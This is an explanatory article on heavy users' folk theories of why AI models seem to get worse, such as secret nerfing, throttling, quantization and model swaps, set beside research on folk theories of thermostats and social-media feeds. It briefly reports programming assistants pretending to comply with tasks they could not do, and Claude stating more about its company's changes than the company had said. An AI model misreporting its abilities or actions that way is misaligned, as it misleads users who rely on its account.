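# Power users' folk theories of AI model behavior and their effects on feedback, trust and lab decisions

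## What can users of an AI model see, and what is hidden from them?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their AI models on servers that customers cannot inspect, so customers see their requests and the answers but very little of what happens in between. When the answers seem to get worse, many heavy users come up with their own explanations: the company has weakened the model, cut its computing power, or trained it to do well on tests at the expense of real work. These explanations are folk theories, which are informal accounts of how a system works that people form from experience and conversation. They matter even when they are wrong, because people who believe them rate answers differently, trust the company less, and sometimes complain loudly enough that it responds.

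In the spring of 2026, a developer found that the output of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had "nosedived". The model's name had not changed, but Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model thinks before it answers. The developer took perhaps a day to fix the problem, and described it on the forum Hacker News in a reply to Boris Cherny (bcherny), the head of Claude Code. Cherny had written that a dialog box in the program announced the change, but this developer had missed it. To a user, a new model under the old name, a bug, a week of harder tasks or bad luck would have looked much the same. Another user, Stella Laurenzo, looked for an answer in the records. Her audit, which InfoQ (2026) describes, covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, the steps at which the model runs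 a command or opens a file.

Both are power users, people who use a model heavily, usually for work, and notice small changes in it. Power users often call what they suspect "nerfing", a term from video games for weakening a weapon that has proved too strong. In AI, it means that a company deliberately weakened a model after release. Evidence that a model got worse does not prove that the company intended it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that some users thought Anthropic was saving money, or moving scarce computing power to Mythos, a stronger model then in testing. Anthropic acknowledged that it had adjusted the default effort but denied that computing constraints or Mythos played any part. Axios also mentions a theory that the model had not declined at all, and users had simply grown used to something that once felt magical.

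People who use a complicated service have an incomplete picture of how it works. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people start booking a hotel through ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and then draw where their data went. Participants had a simpler picture of ChatGPT, which passed the booking to an outside company, than of Gemini, and they trusted ChatGPT's arrangement more. The study was small and concerned privacy rather than quality, but it suggests that trust can depend on how simple a user's picture of a service is.

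### From a typed request to an answer

At least seven layers shape an answer. Companies arrange them differently, so the order here is approximate.

| Layer | Who can change it | Does the model's name change too? | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router: software that decides which model or setting handles a request | The company; the user in part, through a menu | Sometimes | A sudden shift in style or skill, even mid-conversation |
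| System prompt: hidden instructions placed before the user's message | The company in its own app; the developer in an app built on the model | No | Shorter answers, a new tone, new refusals |
| Harness: software that manages instructions, memory and tools | The company, through updates | No, though the program's version number may | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Reasoning effort | The company sets the default; users can often change it; employers can cap it | Usually not | Faster but shallower work, or the reverse |
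| Weights: the learned numbers that make up the model | The company | Usually for a pinned version; not always in an app | Broad changes in ability and manner |
| Numerical precision and hardware | The company or its cloud provider | No | Usually nothing; sometimes different or worse answers |
| Random sampling | The company; sometimes a developer | No | Different answers to the same prompt |

### Which model answers

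One name in ChatGPT's menu can refer to more than one model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the entry "GPT-6" covers GPT-6 Sol, which answers at the levels from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra, which answers at the Pro level. When subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

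Companies also switch models for safety reasons. In 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that could send a single message on an emotional topic to a different model, and users had to ask which model was active, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic was more open when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests, and when they flag one, for example about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic promised to tell users each time and said the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

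According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a Claude Code session that has fallen back to the older model stays there until the user switches back, so a user who misses the notice may not realize they are still on that model. The first message can trigger the switch because Claude Code sends details of the user's project with it, and a folder full of security code can look suspicious. The flagged request's effort level also carries over, so a session running at medium stays at medium on Opus 4.8, even though that model normally starts at high.

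Some users suspect that routers also exist to save money. The Decoder reported that suspicion after OpenAI introduced automatic routing with GPT-5 in 2025. It resurfaced in a more specific form in August 2026, when a user wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, that technical data behind the page named a GPT-5.5 mini model while the screen still showed GPT-5.6 Sol. Another participant said that OpenAI's servers never send such information to users. OpenAI's staff replied that they had "worked on improving this behaviour", that account activity could temporarily limit access to some models even for paying subscribers, and that they could give no details of the checks. The reply confirms that hidden checks can restrict access, but leaves open whether the label was false. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists some possible triggers,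 including failed logins, recent subscription changes and suspected violations of its terms.

### Instructions, software and effort

A company can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model, and users ordinarily see only the effects. The harness passes messages along, and it also controls which parts of a long conversation the model receives again and which tools the model can use.

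It also decides how much of the model's reasoning appears on the screen, which caused confusion in the Claude Code dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic began hiding the reasoning. Cherny insisted that the model was still thinking just as much, and warned that anyone who studied locally stored transcripts would find the raw reasoning missing. A user could easily mistake the missing text for a cut in reasoning. But Cherny also listed two changes, made within weeks of this one, that did affect how much the model thought. In February Anthropic had let the model decide for itself how long to think, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

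Even a user who knows about effort may not control it. Companies that buy Claude for their staff can cap the level. If an employee whose account is capped enters a command for a higher level in an interactive session, Claude Code runs at the cap and, according to Anthropic, records the warning in a debug log, where few people would look. OpenAI says that typing "think harder" in ChatGPT does not raise the conversation's thinking level on the Plus and Pro plans.

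### Weights, chips and chance

By a new model, most people mean a change of weights, which usually but not always brings a new name. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats, with more focused answers and fewer factual errors. OpenAI left the version in its Work and Codex products unchanged, so the same name then covered two versions. It did not specify how much of the difference was in the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

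The weights then have to run on chips. A company can save money by storing the weights at lower precision, called quantization, but this can reduce accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that less deliberate differences can also change answers, including the number and version of the graphics processors and how many requests they handle together. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain of thought and affect accuracy.

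Chance comes in at the last step. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over all the candidate tokens *j*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting for randomness. If there are only two candidates and one scores a point higher, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

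In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

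The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. A user's answer therefore depends, very slightly, on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When He rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new method was slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

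The answers differed in He's experiment, but it did not test whether a heavier server load made them worse.

Users of a chat app generally can't reduce the randomness of a model's answers, and some developers can't either. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not let developers set the temperature, which controls this randomness, or see the probabilities of its tokens. Chance alone can make a model seem to have gotten worse. If an assistant has an independent 80% chance of getting each task right and a developer gives it five tasks a day, it will fail at least two of them on about one day in four, even if nothing has changed.

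### The model and the service

"Claude got worse" can mean that the model changed because Anthropic replaced the weights. It can also mean that the weights stayed the same but a change to the router, the instructions, the harness, the effort setting or the machinery altered the service. Much of the disagreement between users and companies comes from confusing changes to the model with changes to the service.

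For example, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the Claude Code complaints to changes in effort, harness and system prompt, and said "We never intentionally degrade our models". Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had a basis in real problems and that the models were not to blame. Both statements can be true. Someone who pays for working code has little reason to care which layer failed, so saying that the model is unchanged does not by itself answer the complaint. The layer does affect what the user can do next, though. A user can easily raise a lowered effort setting, but if the company has replaced the weights, the user can only go back to the old version while the company still offers it.

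### Apps and pinned versions

In an app, the company chooses nearly everything. A developer can instead send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer then writes the system prompt, supplies the harness, often sets the effort, and can specify an exact version of the model, which engineers call pinning.

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that an updated model gets a new ID. This promise doesn't cover aliases. In Claude Code, the alias "sonnet" currently means Claude Sonnet 5.5 for people who connect to Anthropic directly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for those who connect through Amazon Bedrock, so two colleagues who type the same alias can get different models. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI switched it to a different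 model in June, August, October and November 2026, and recommends models with fixed names for serious work.

Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee that its behavior stays the same. According to Anthropic, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change behind a pinned ID, and an update to this infrastructure is the most likely reason when a stable version starts to behave oddly. OpenAI had a worse case in September 2026, when a bug in its image encoding damaged GPT-6 Sol's and GPT-6 Luna's understanding of pictures, in the API as well as in Codex. OpenAI fixed the bug three days after the models' release, without changing their names, and advised developers to rerun their tests. Customers can't examine these models' weights, so they also have to trust the company's promise that the weights don't change.

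### How ratings reach a lab

Companies learn about all this partly from users. Anthropic said it was able to find the faults thanks to people who used Claude Code's /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. At first, though, it had trouble telling their reports from the normal variation in user feedback. Chat apps also let people give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose the better of two, and labs can use those judgments to train later models. Users are judging an answer that every layer helped to produce, but the training changes only the weights. Someone who is convinced that the company has nerfed the model may give a thumbs-down to an answer they would have accepted a month earlier, and the lab can't tell why from the rating.

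## What has research found about folk theories of algorithms?

People who suspect that a company has weakened a model usually can't check, so they act on their best guess. Researchers have studied such guesses for about forty years, first about household machines and later about social media. There is less research on AI chatbots, and it is more recent.

### A wrong theory that works

For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) asked people in Michigan how their thermostats worked. Some held what Kempton called the feedback theory, that the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep that temperature steady. Others held the valve theory, that the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Engineers accept the feedback theory because the furnace runs at one speed.

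Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, was the clearest valve theorist. He called himself ignorant about thermostats but explained in detail how to run one. When he was cold, he might turn the dial up high and later turn it back down. During the interview, he worked out part of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

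Two of the 12 people in Kempton's detailed interviews described the full valve theory, and at least three more described part of it. Kempton combined these interviews with two studies by other researchers and estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of the theory, though this is a rough figure based on very few people.

Valve theorists often turned the heat down at night because they expected a lower setting to burn less fuel. This does save fuel, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat. One woman's husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, insisted that reheating the house in the morning would cancel the savings. He understood how the thermostat worked but was wrong about the savings because he had left out heat loss.

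The valve theory also has drawbacks. People who think they control the flow of heat by hand may adjust the dial all day, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it down. In one New Jersey house, automatic recordings showed the setting changing at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake. But Kempton couldn't interview that family, and a quarrel about the temperature would have produced the same pattern.

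Kempton may give the valve theory too much credit, because someone who understands feedback can also turn up the heat for a while after coming in from the cold. But the main point, that people can be wrong about a mechanism and still act well, remains true. A programmer who wrongly believes that a company has throttled a model may start checking the code the model writes more carefully, which is a good habit anyway.

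Many people never act on their theories. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* tracked the use of heating controls in 47 flats for a year, and about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls.

### Facebook's feed

Facebook users can't inspect the software that chooses which posts they see, and in the early 2010s many didn't know it existed. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) found that 62.5% of the 40 Facebook users they studied were unaware that Facebook filtered their feeds. The sessions took place in 2013, according to Social Science Space, so awareness may well be higher today.

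The researchers built a tool called FeedVis that showed people the posts Facebook had left out of their feeds. Those who hadn't known about the filtering were surprised and angry, and missing posts from close friends and family upset participants most. People who don't know that software is involved still explain what they see, and many of these participants had put the gaps down to their friends' decisions. The study's title quotes one who had assumed that the friendship wasn't very close.

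The anger didn't always last. When participants could choose whose posts to see, many changed little and decided that Facebook's algorithm was pretty good, according to Joho the Blog's notes on a 2017 talk by Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers.

Eslami, Karahalios and others followed this up in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). They interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of the feed. One display had deliberate "seams", visible hints about how the algorithm worked. The researchers found ten folk theories, including that Facebook favored the friends a user interacted with most, that it balanced different types of friends, and that it chose at random.

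In the talk, Karahalios called only two of the theories useful. One is that the feed follows a user's own engagement, and the other is that the user can steer it as if from a control panel. Both give users something to try, unlike the theory that the feed is random, although Karahalios added that Facebook's tools for acting on them were poor.

### Abstract and operational theories

In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon order posts by algorithm instead of by time. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the five days that followed. They classified 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Of the hand-classified tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

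Only 2,321 of those tweets, or 23%, contained a theory of what the algorithm would do. DeVito and colleagues sorted these theories into two groups. Abstract theories treat the algorithm as an outside force that will change things, usually for the worse. Operational theories name some basis for the algorithm's choices.

| Group | Theory | What the user expects | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Generic | The algorithm will affect the timeline somehow | 778 |
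| Abstract | Opposition | It will be the opposite of a timeline in order of time | 713 |
| Abstract | Comparison | It will make Twitter work like another platform, such as Facebook | 113 |
| Operational | Popularity | It will favor popular posts and accounts | 270 |
| Operational | Platform-directed | It will show what Twitter wants people to see | 266 |
| Operational | Relevance | It will guess what each person wants from clicks and similar data | 181 |

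More than two-thirds of the theories were abstract, and these tended to go with general complaints. Among angry tweets that contained a theory but named no particular grievance, the generic theory was the most common. Operational theories tended to go with specific complaints, for example that live coverage of sports or earthquakes would suffer. People who expected a popularity contest were unusually likely to sound resigned, and some talked of leaving.

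DeVito and colleagues suggest that a more detailed theory may lead to a more detailed complaint, which is more useful to a company, but they note that they haven't shown cause and effect. People may first decide what they stand to lose and then settle on a theory that explains it. Some of the overlap between theories and complaints also comes from the categories themselves. Calling the change a cash grab, for example, already implies much of the theory that Twitter will show people whatever serves its own interests.

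Complaints about AI differ in the same way. An engineer can check a complaint like "it stops reading files before it edits them" but has nowhere to start with "they ruined it." A specific theory can still be false, though. DeVito and colleagues treat BuzzFeed's report as false, although Twitter did add some small features that promoted relevant tweets. Either way, the users with the most detailed theories were guessing how a system worked before they had used it.

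### Where the theories come from

For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. Each participant arranged cards to show what they thought determined who saw their posts. The interviewer then handed over cards with other possible factors and watched what the participant did with them.

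Almost all participants (89%) relied on what they had seen on the platform. For instance, an exchange student from Singapore noticed that posts by friends in the United States didn't rank above posts from home, and concluded that Instagram didn't use location to rank posts. Half of the participants also used outside sources, such as friends, partners and news articles. Everyone who relied only on the platform had above-average web skills, while everyone who relied only on outside sources had below-average skills.

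Most of the theories were easy to change. The researchers judged 17 of the 28 participants to be flexible, including one who stated a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. Eight held rigid theories, and one of them rejected every new card and repeatedly said that they trusted their own observations. The rigid theorists tended to rely on their own experience and draw long inferences from it, with little input from anyone else. This is a concern for heavy users of AI because they have a great deal of experience to draw on.

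The study can't confirm that worry because its participants were light to moderate users. DeVito and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since power users might have had expert knowledge in place of folk theories. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) instead uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, whoever gives it, and researchers and policymakers can hold folk theories alongside technical knowledge. Lin's definition fits power users better, because a software engineer may know exactly what quantization is and still have no evidence that a company used it on a given day.

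Platforms also keep changing, so a theory that was right last year may be wrong now. DeVito (2021) studied LGBTQ+ users who had strong reasons to care who saw their posts, and argues in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* that such changes force people to reassess their theories constantly.

### Shadowbanning and "black box gaslighting"

In all these studies the company stayed mostly in the background, but on Instagram it took a side. Influencers there make money by reaching people, and when a post suddenly reaches almost no one, many suspect a shadowban. The word came from internet forums around 2001, where it meant secretly hiding everything a person posted from everyone else. People now use it for many subtler ways of reducing a post's audience without telling its author.

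Cotter (2021), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, interviewed 17 influencers and read posts, blogs and videos about the dispute over shadowbanning. Influencers typically noticed that their usual hashtags no longer brought any views, compared notes with others, and concluded that Instagram was punishing certain hashtags or behavior that looked like spam. One influencer used a second account to check whether her posts appeared under their hashtags, and often they didn't.

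Instagram said in 2018 that shadowbanning was not real. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* recounts that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing". Yet Instagram did hide recent posts under some hashtags and limit the spread of material that broke its rules. The denial was defensible if shadowbanning meant a secret and total ban, but it was misleading as an answer to people who had lost much of their audience and wanted to know why.

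Cotter uses the term "black box gaslighting" for a platform making users doubt what they know about its algorithms, whose workings they can't see. Instagram knows more about its algorithms than anyone else, so influencers tend to believe what it says about them. When Instagram denied shadowbanning (hiding users' posts without telling them) but didn't explain what else might have caused influencers' posts to lose views, some concluded that they had been mistaken. Those who kept insisting that they had been shadowbanned risked looking irrational, which is a serious problem for anyone who sells advice about Instagram. Others stopped believing Instagram and relied more on one another.

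Other platforms did much the same. In December 2019, Twitter said of shadowbanning, "we don't do it", according to The Daily Dot's *Report says shadowbanning is real*. Inforrm (2022), a media law blog, reports that platforms typically deny shadowbanning in its 2001 sense, and have blamed users' loss of reach on technical glitches, dull posts or chance. Any of these can be the true cause in a particular case, and a user generally can't tell a hidden penalty from an unpopular post. But platforms do reduce the reach of some posts that they don't remove, as Gillespie (2022) describes in *Do Not Recommend*. Gillespie names YouTube and Facebook as the most open about this, under what they call their "borderline content" policies.

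"Gaslighting" has a weakness as a research term. Cotter grants that nobody outside Instagram can know what the company intended. A company that denied a false rumor would also make believers doubt themselves, and nobody should call that gaslighting. To use the term fairly, a critic needs independent evidence that the users were at least partly right, and there was some in Instagram's case.

Instagram later introduced Account Status, a tool that tells users about some restrictions on their accounts. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) evaluated its notices and appeals. Are says in LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* that the tool and Meta's paid customer support had left users feeling "scammed and gaslit". Notices of penalties did little for trust when they didn't explain the decision or give users a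 workable way to challenge it. Samuel Mayworm, whose research is the subject of the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*, recommends that platforms explain why they suppress certain kinds of content and stop denying that they do.

### Do AI labs do the same?

If customers hear that the model is the same when another part of the service has changed, they may decide that they imagined the decline, much as some influencers did.

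Cotter's idea of black box gaslighting requires a denial that leaves people with no explanation for what they saw. The Claude Code dispute of spring 2026 fits this poorly, because Anthropic denied any intent to degrade its models but also explained what had changed. OpenAI's reply to the forum user who suspected a hidden switch to a smaller model comes closer, because staff refused to describe the checks that restrict access, although they admitted that such checks exist.

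AI users also depend less on the company's word than influencers do. Stella Laurenzo, for example, could audit thousands of her own Claude Code sessions. An influencer has a record of views, but those views depend on what thousands of other people posted and looked at that day, and only Instagram has those data. AI users can also try a competitor's model on the same task, while an influencer who switches platforms may lose most of their audience. A lab's denial should therefore be easier to challenge than Instagram's, at least for users who keep records. Casual users who delete their conversations are in roughly the same position as influencers.

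### What chatbot users believe

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) reports on focus groups with laypeople about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what it is like, and what they could expect from it. They built these theories from their own conversations with chatbots, from comparisons with familiar objects, and by interpreting terms like "machine learning". Such terms can easily mislead. "Machine learning" may suggest to people that the model learns from every chat, and they could then take a run of bad answers as a sign that it had picked up bad habits from other users. In fact, as Lin explains, the model's weights stay fixed while people use it.

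Some of the research leaves out the inconsistent chatbot behavior that power users argue about. In the pilot sessions of the hotel-booking study by Wang and colleagues, people kept getting inconsistent responses, partly because they worded their requests differently. The researchers therefore gave everyone the same prompts and showed them a screenshot of a successful booking. That was reasonable in a study of privacy, but it meant that participants never had to explain why a chatbot had worked one day and failed the next.

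For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. They found 450 in which the user seemed to expect something the assistant couldn't do, such as open a web page or run code. They also wanted to find people confused by different answers to the same question, but couldn't because few users repeated a prompt. This confusion may be common, but chat logs show little of it.

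They also found that when users asked for the impossible, the assistant explicitly refused only in a minority of cases and sometimes pretended to comply. Unlike a social media feed, a chatbot answers questions about its own abilities, and users can base their theories on false answers. A model's answer about whether its company has nerfed it is therefore very weak evidence.

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy, apparent commercial bias and unfounded agreement. They often missed flattery and wordiness or took them for normal chatbot behavior, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgment. Most resisted the manipulation they recognized, but a smaller group accepted some of it as comforting or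 convenient. Participants variously blamed the company, the model and the user, and many thought responsibility was shared or unclear.

Blame is hard to assign here because training can produce flattery that nobody at the company asked for, and Shi and colleagues chose to count manipulation whether or not anyone intended it. Users who complain of "nerfing" assume the company did it on purpose. Participants in the study could also compare replies easily because they saw both together, whereas a power user who says a model has become more flattering since last month has to compare today's answer with their memory of earlier ones.

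### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

An influencer can't repeat a test on a feed under the same conditions, because a second upload of the same photo competes with different posts and reaches people who may have seen it before. A user of a language model can give it the same prompt twenty times in fresh conversations and count the failures. The model writes a new answer each time, and the answers vary at random, so a single failure is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

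Lin's distinction between a model's distribution, meaning the whole range of answers it might give and how likely each one is, and a single sample from it helps here. Suppose that a model used to solve a certain kind of problem 80% of the time, and that a user sees a 10% chance that a recent change has cut this to 60%. One failure is twice as likely if the change is real (40% against 20%). By Bayes' rule, the user should now put the chance of a change at

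(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 18%.

After five independent failures in a row, the figure is 78%. Influencers can rarely collect evidence like that, but AI users can if they know how often the model succeeded before, which most people don't track.

Randomness can also make a mistaken theory look right. Imagine a user who believes that the company throttles the model in the afternoon. The model fails to solve a problem at 3 p.m., and the user tries again at midnight. If the model solves that problem 80% of the time at any hour, the second attempt will usually succeed and leave the user more convinced of the theory. Like Bill with his thermostat, the user has found a method that works, since a failed prompt is often worth retrying, but an immediate retry would have been just as likely to succeed.

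## What do heavy users believe when a model seems worse?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, a Reddit user told others to "screenshot and save everything you can", because they would need proof once the company had quietly made the model worse. The user already had an explanation for a decline that had not yet happened. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) quotes the post, lightly reworded to protect the user.

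Most of heavy users' explanations are versions of six theories: the company nerfed the model on purpose, throttles it at busy hours, quantized it in secret, swapped in a cheaper one, "lobotomized" it with safety training, or overfitted it to benchmarks, the standard tests that labs use to compare models. Lin notes that slogans about language models can turn into folk theories, and some of these words may do the same. A person can first use "quantized" as slang for "bad" and later come to believe that the company really did quantize the model.

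| Theory | What it means technically | Motive users suspect | What people would observe if it were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nerfing | The company knowingly lowers quality after release, by any means | Saving money, freeing chips for another model, selling a dearer plan | A lasting drop from a particular date, and internal evidence that the company expected it |
| Throttling at busy hours | The service does less computing per request when demand is high | Serving more people with the same chips | Shorter reasoning and more failures at the same hours each day |
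| Secret quantization | The company stores the weights at lower precision | Cheaper memory and computing | A small, steady loss at all hours, with little change in style |
| Swap to a cheaper model | Another model answers under the same name | Cheaper computing, or relief for crowded servers | A sudden change in style, knowledge and skill together |
| "Lobotomized" by safety training | Retraining makes the model refuse more and damages other abilities | Avoiding scandals and lawsuits | More refusals on sensitive topics, and worse work on harmless ones |
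| Overfitting or "benchmaxxing" | The model fits a test so closely that its skill doesn't carry over | Good headlines at launch | High scores on known tests, lower scores on fresh ones, and disappointment from the first day |

Most of these motives are financial, so a convincing motive doesn't help much in choosing between the theories. Timing helps more. A problem that comes and goes with the time of day suggests throttling, and one present since the model's release can't be the result of a later cut.

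### Deliberate nerfing

Because nerfing is a claim about intention, it would take something like an internal memo to prove it.

Some users also think companies want to push them toward more expensive plans. In one post that Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected, a user accused Anthropic of limiting Pro subscribers "to promote the expensive Max". The suspicion that companies secretly cut quality to save money leads to a prediction users could check. When the model thinks longer, a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the company more, while a customer who pays by the token brings in more revenue. Axios reported that by April 2026 Anthropic had moved its large business customers to pricing based entirely on usage. If Anthropic were cutting quality to save money, subscribers should get worse answers and those customers mostly shouldn't. The prediction is weaker if chips are scarce, since the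 company might then cut everyone's share.

Some users who believe a model has gotten worse accept little as evidence against that belief. Anthropic acknowledged a bug that affected Opus 4.1 in late August 2025 and then marked it as fixed. A user who still found the model worse wrote that "the denial is more concerning than the actual bug". This user took both the acknowledged bug and the company's statement that it was fixed as evidence of decline. The user may have been right that something was still wrong, but a list of tasks the model used to complete and now failed would have been better evidence than the denial.

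Others ask the model, as the analyst Patrick Moorhead did during the 2026 dispute. According to Claude's reply, the "secret nerfing" story went too far, but Anthropic had reduced default thinking everywhere, including on claude.ai. The reply sounded balanced but went beyond what Anthropic had told Axios, which covered only a change in Claude Code. Claude, like its users, can't inspect Anthropic's servers.

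### Throttling at busy hours

When demand surges, a company with a fixed number of chips can make users wait, turn some away, limit how much each can use, or do less computing for each request. Only the last makes the answers worse, and it is the only one users can't see.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, demand overwhelmed the service. Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted 119 posts about DeepSeek's models in the 25 days before the release and 2,253 in the 25 days after. The share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points. Many people complained about errors, downtime and being unable to get in. The shortage of computing power led largely to missing answers rather than bad ones.

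Anthropic also rationed Claude openly in 2025, with weekly limits on use. One subscriber complained that the limit cut them off "right in the middle of a task". Open rationing may make secret rationing easier to believe, because customers can infer from it that the company is short of chips. But it also shows that the company can manage a shortage without deceiving anyone.

People may also confuse a slow model with a bad one. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, found that the share of posts about slow responses on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum rose from 1.1% in January 2023 to 2.2% in November 2025. A crowded server can be slow and still give answers of the same quality. To support the throttling theory, a user would have to give the model the same tasks at busy and quiet hours over many days and find more failures at the busy hours.

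### Quantization and cheaper models

Quantizing a model or swapping it for a smaller one would save a company money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds a less sinister reason, that a provider may send requests to a different version when the one a customer asked for is overloaded.

Cai and colleagues compared several open models with versions quantized to 8 bits. Meta's large Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. Its score fell from 88.4% to 87.5% on school math problems but rose from 30% to 33% on a set of hard science questions. The small Llama-3-8B lost more, dropping from 20% to 15% on harder math problems. The researchers also trained software to tell a model's normal writing from its quantized writing, and it did no better than chance.

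If a company quietly quantized a large model to 8 bits, then, most users probably wouldn't notice. Quantization is technically plausible but a poor explanation for a model that seems to have become much worse overnight. Precision below 8 bits can do more harm. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested how well quantized models explain their own answers. Larger models again lost less, and full-precision models didn't consistently do better. But Llama 3 models' explanations became less faithful to what had produced the answer, especially at 4 bits. These tests all used fairly short tasks, and small errors might add up over hours of programming.

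A swap to a different model should be easier to notice than quantization. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of software distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. A user's report that tone, knowledge and skill all changed on the same day fits a swap better than quantization.

Switching to a lower-scoring model may not show up in finished work. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and its users knew they had lost it. Most moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked the pull requests (proposed code changes) of 297 of these users. The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage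 points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

This measure had little room to change. More than 90% of the pull requests already went through, and in a sample that Hua checked, pull request authors had approved 95% of the merges themselves. The developers may have had to correct Opus 4.8 more often, which the data wouldn't show. But if people's finished work changed so little when they knowingly lost the better model, it is not a sensitive way to detect a secret swap.

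### "Lobotomized" by safety training

People call a model lobotomized when it refuses more requests, hedges its answers or seems to have lost its personality. They usually blame safety training, which changes the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. If that training damaged the weights, the model could get worse at anything, while a separate classifier affects only the requests it flags.

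Comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5 gives a rough measure of how much safeguards reduce performance, because they are the same model with different safeguards. According to figures Hua collected from Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80.0%, so the safeguards had almost no effect on that benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests difficult command-line tasks, Fable 5 led the older Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points. Hua attributes the small lead largely to safety refusals, which made one in five of Fable 5's runs fall back to Opus 4.8.

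So a programmer who kept getting that fallback could fairly say safety measures had made the service worse, but would be wrong to say they had damaged the model. Comparing the two models can't show whether safety training harms the weights, because both models have the same weights.

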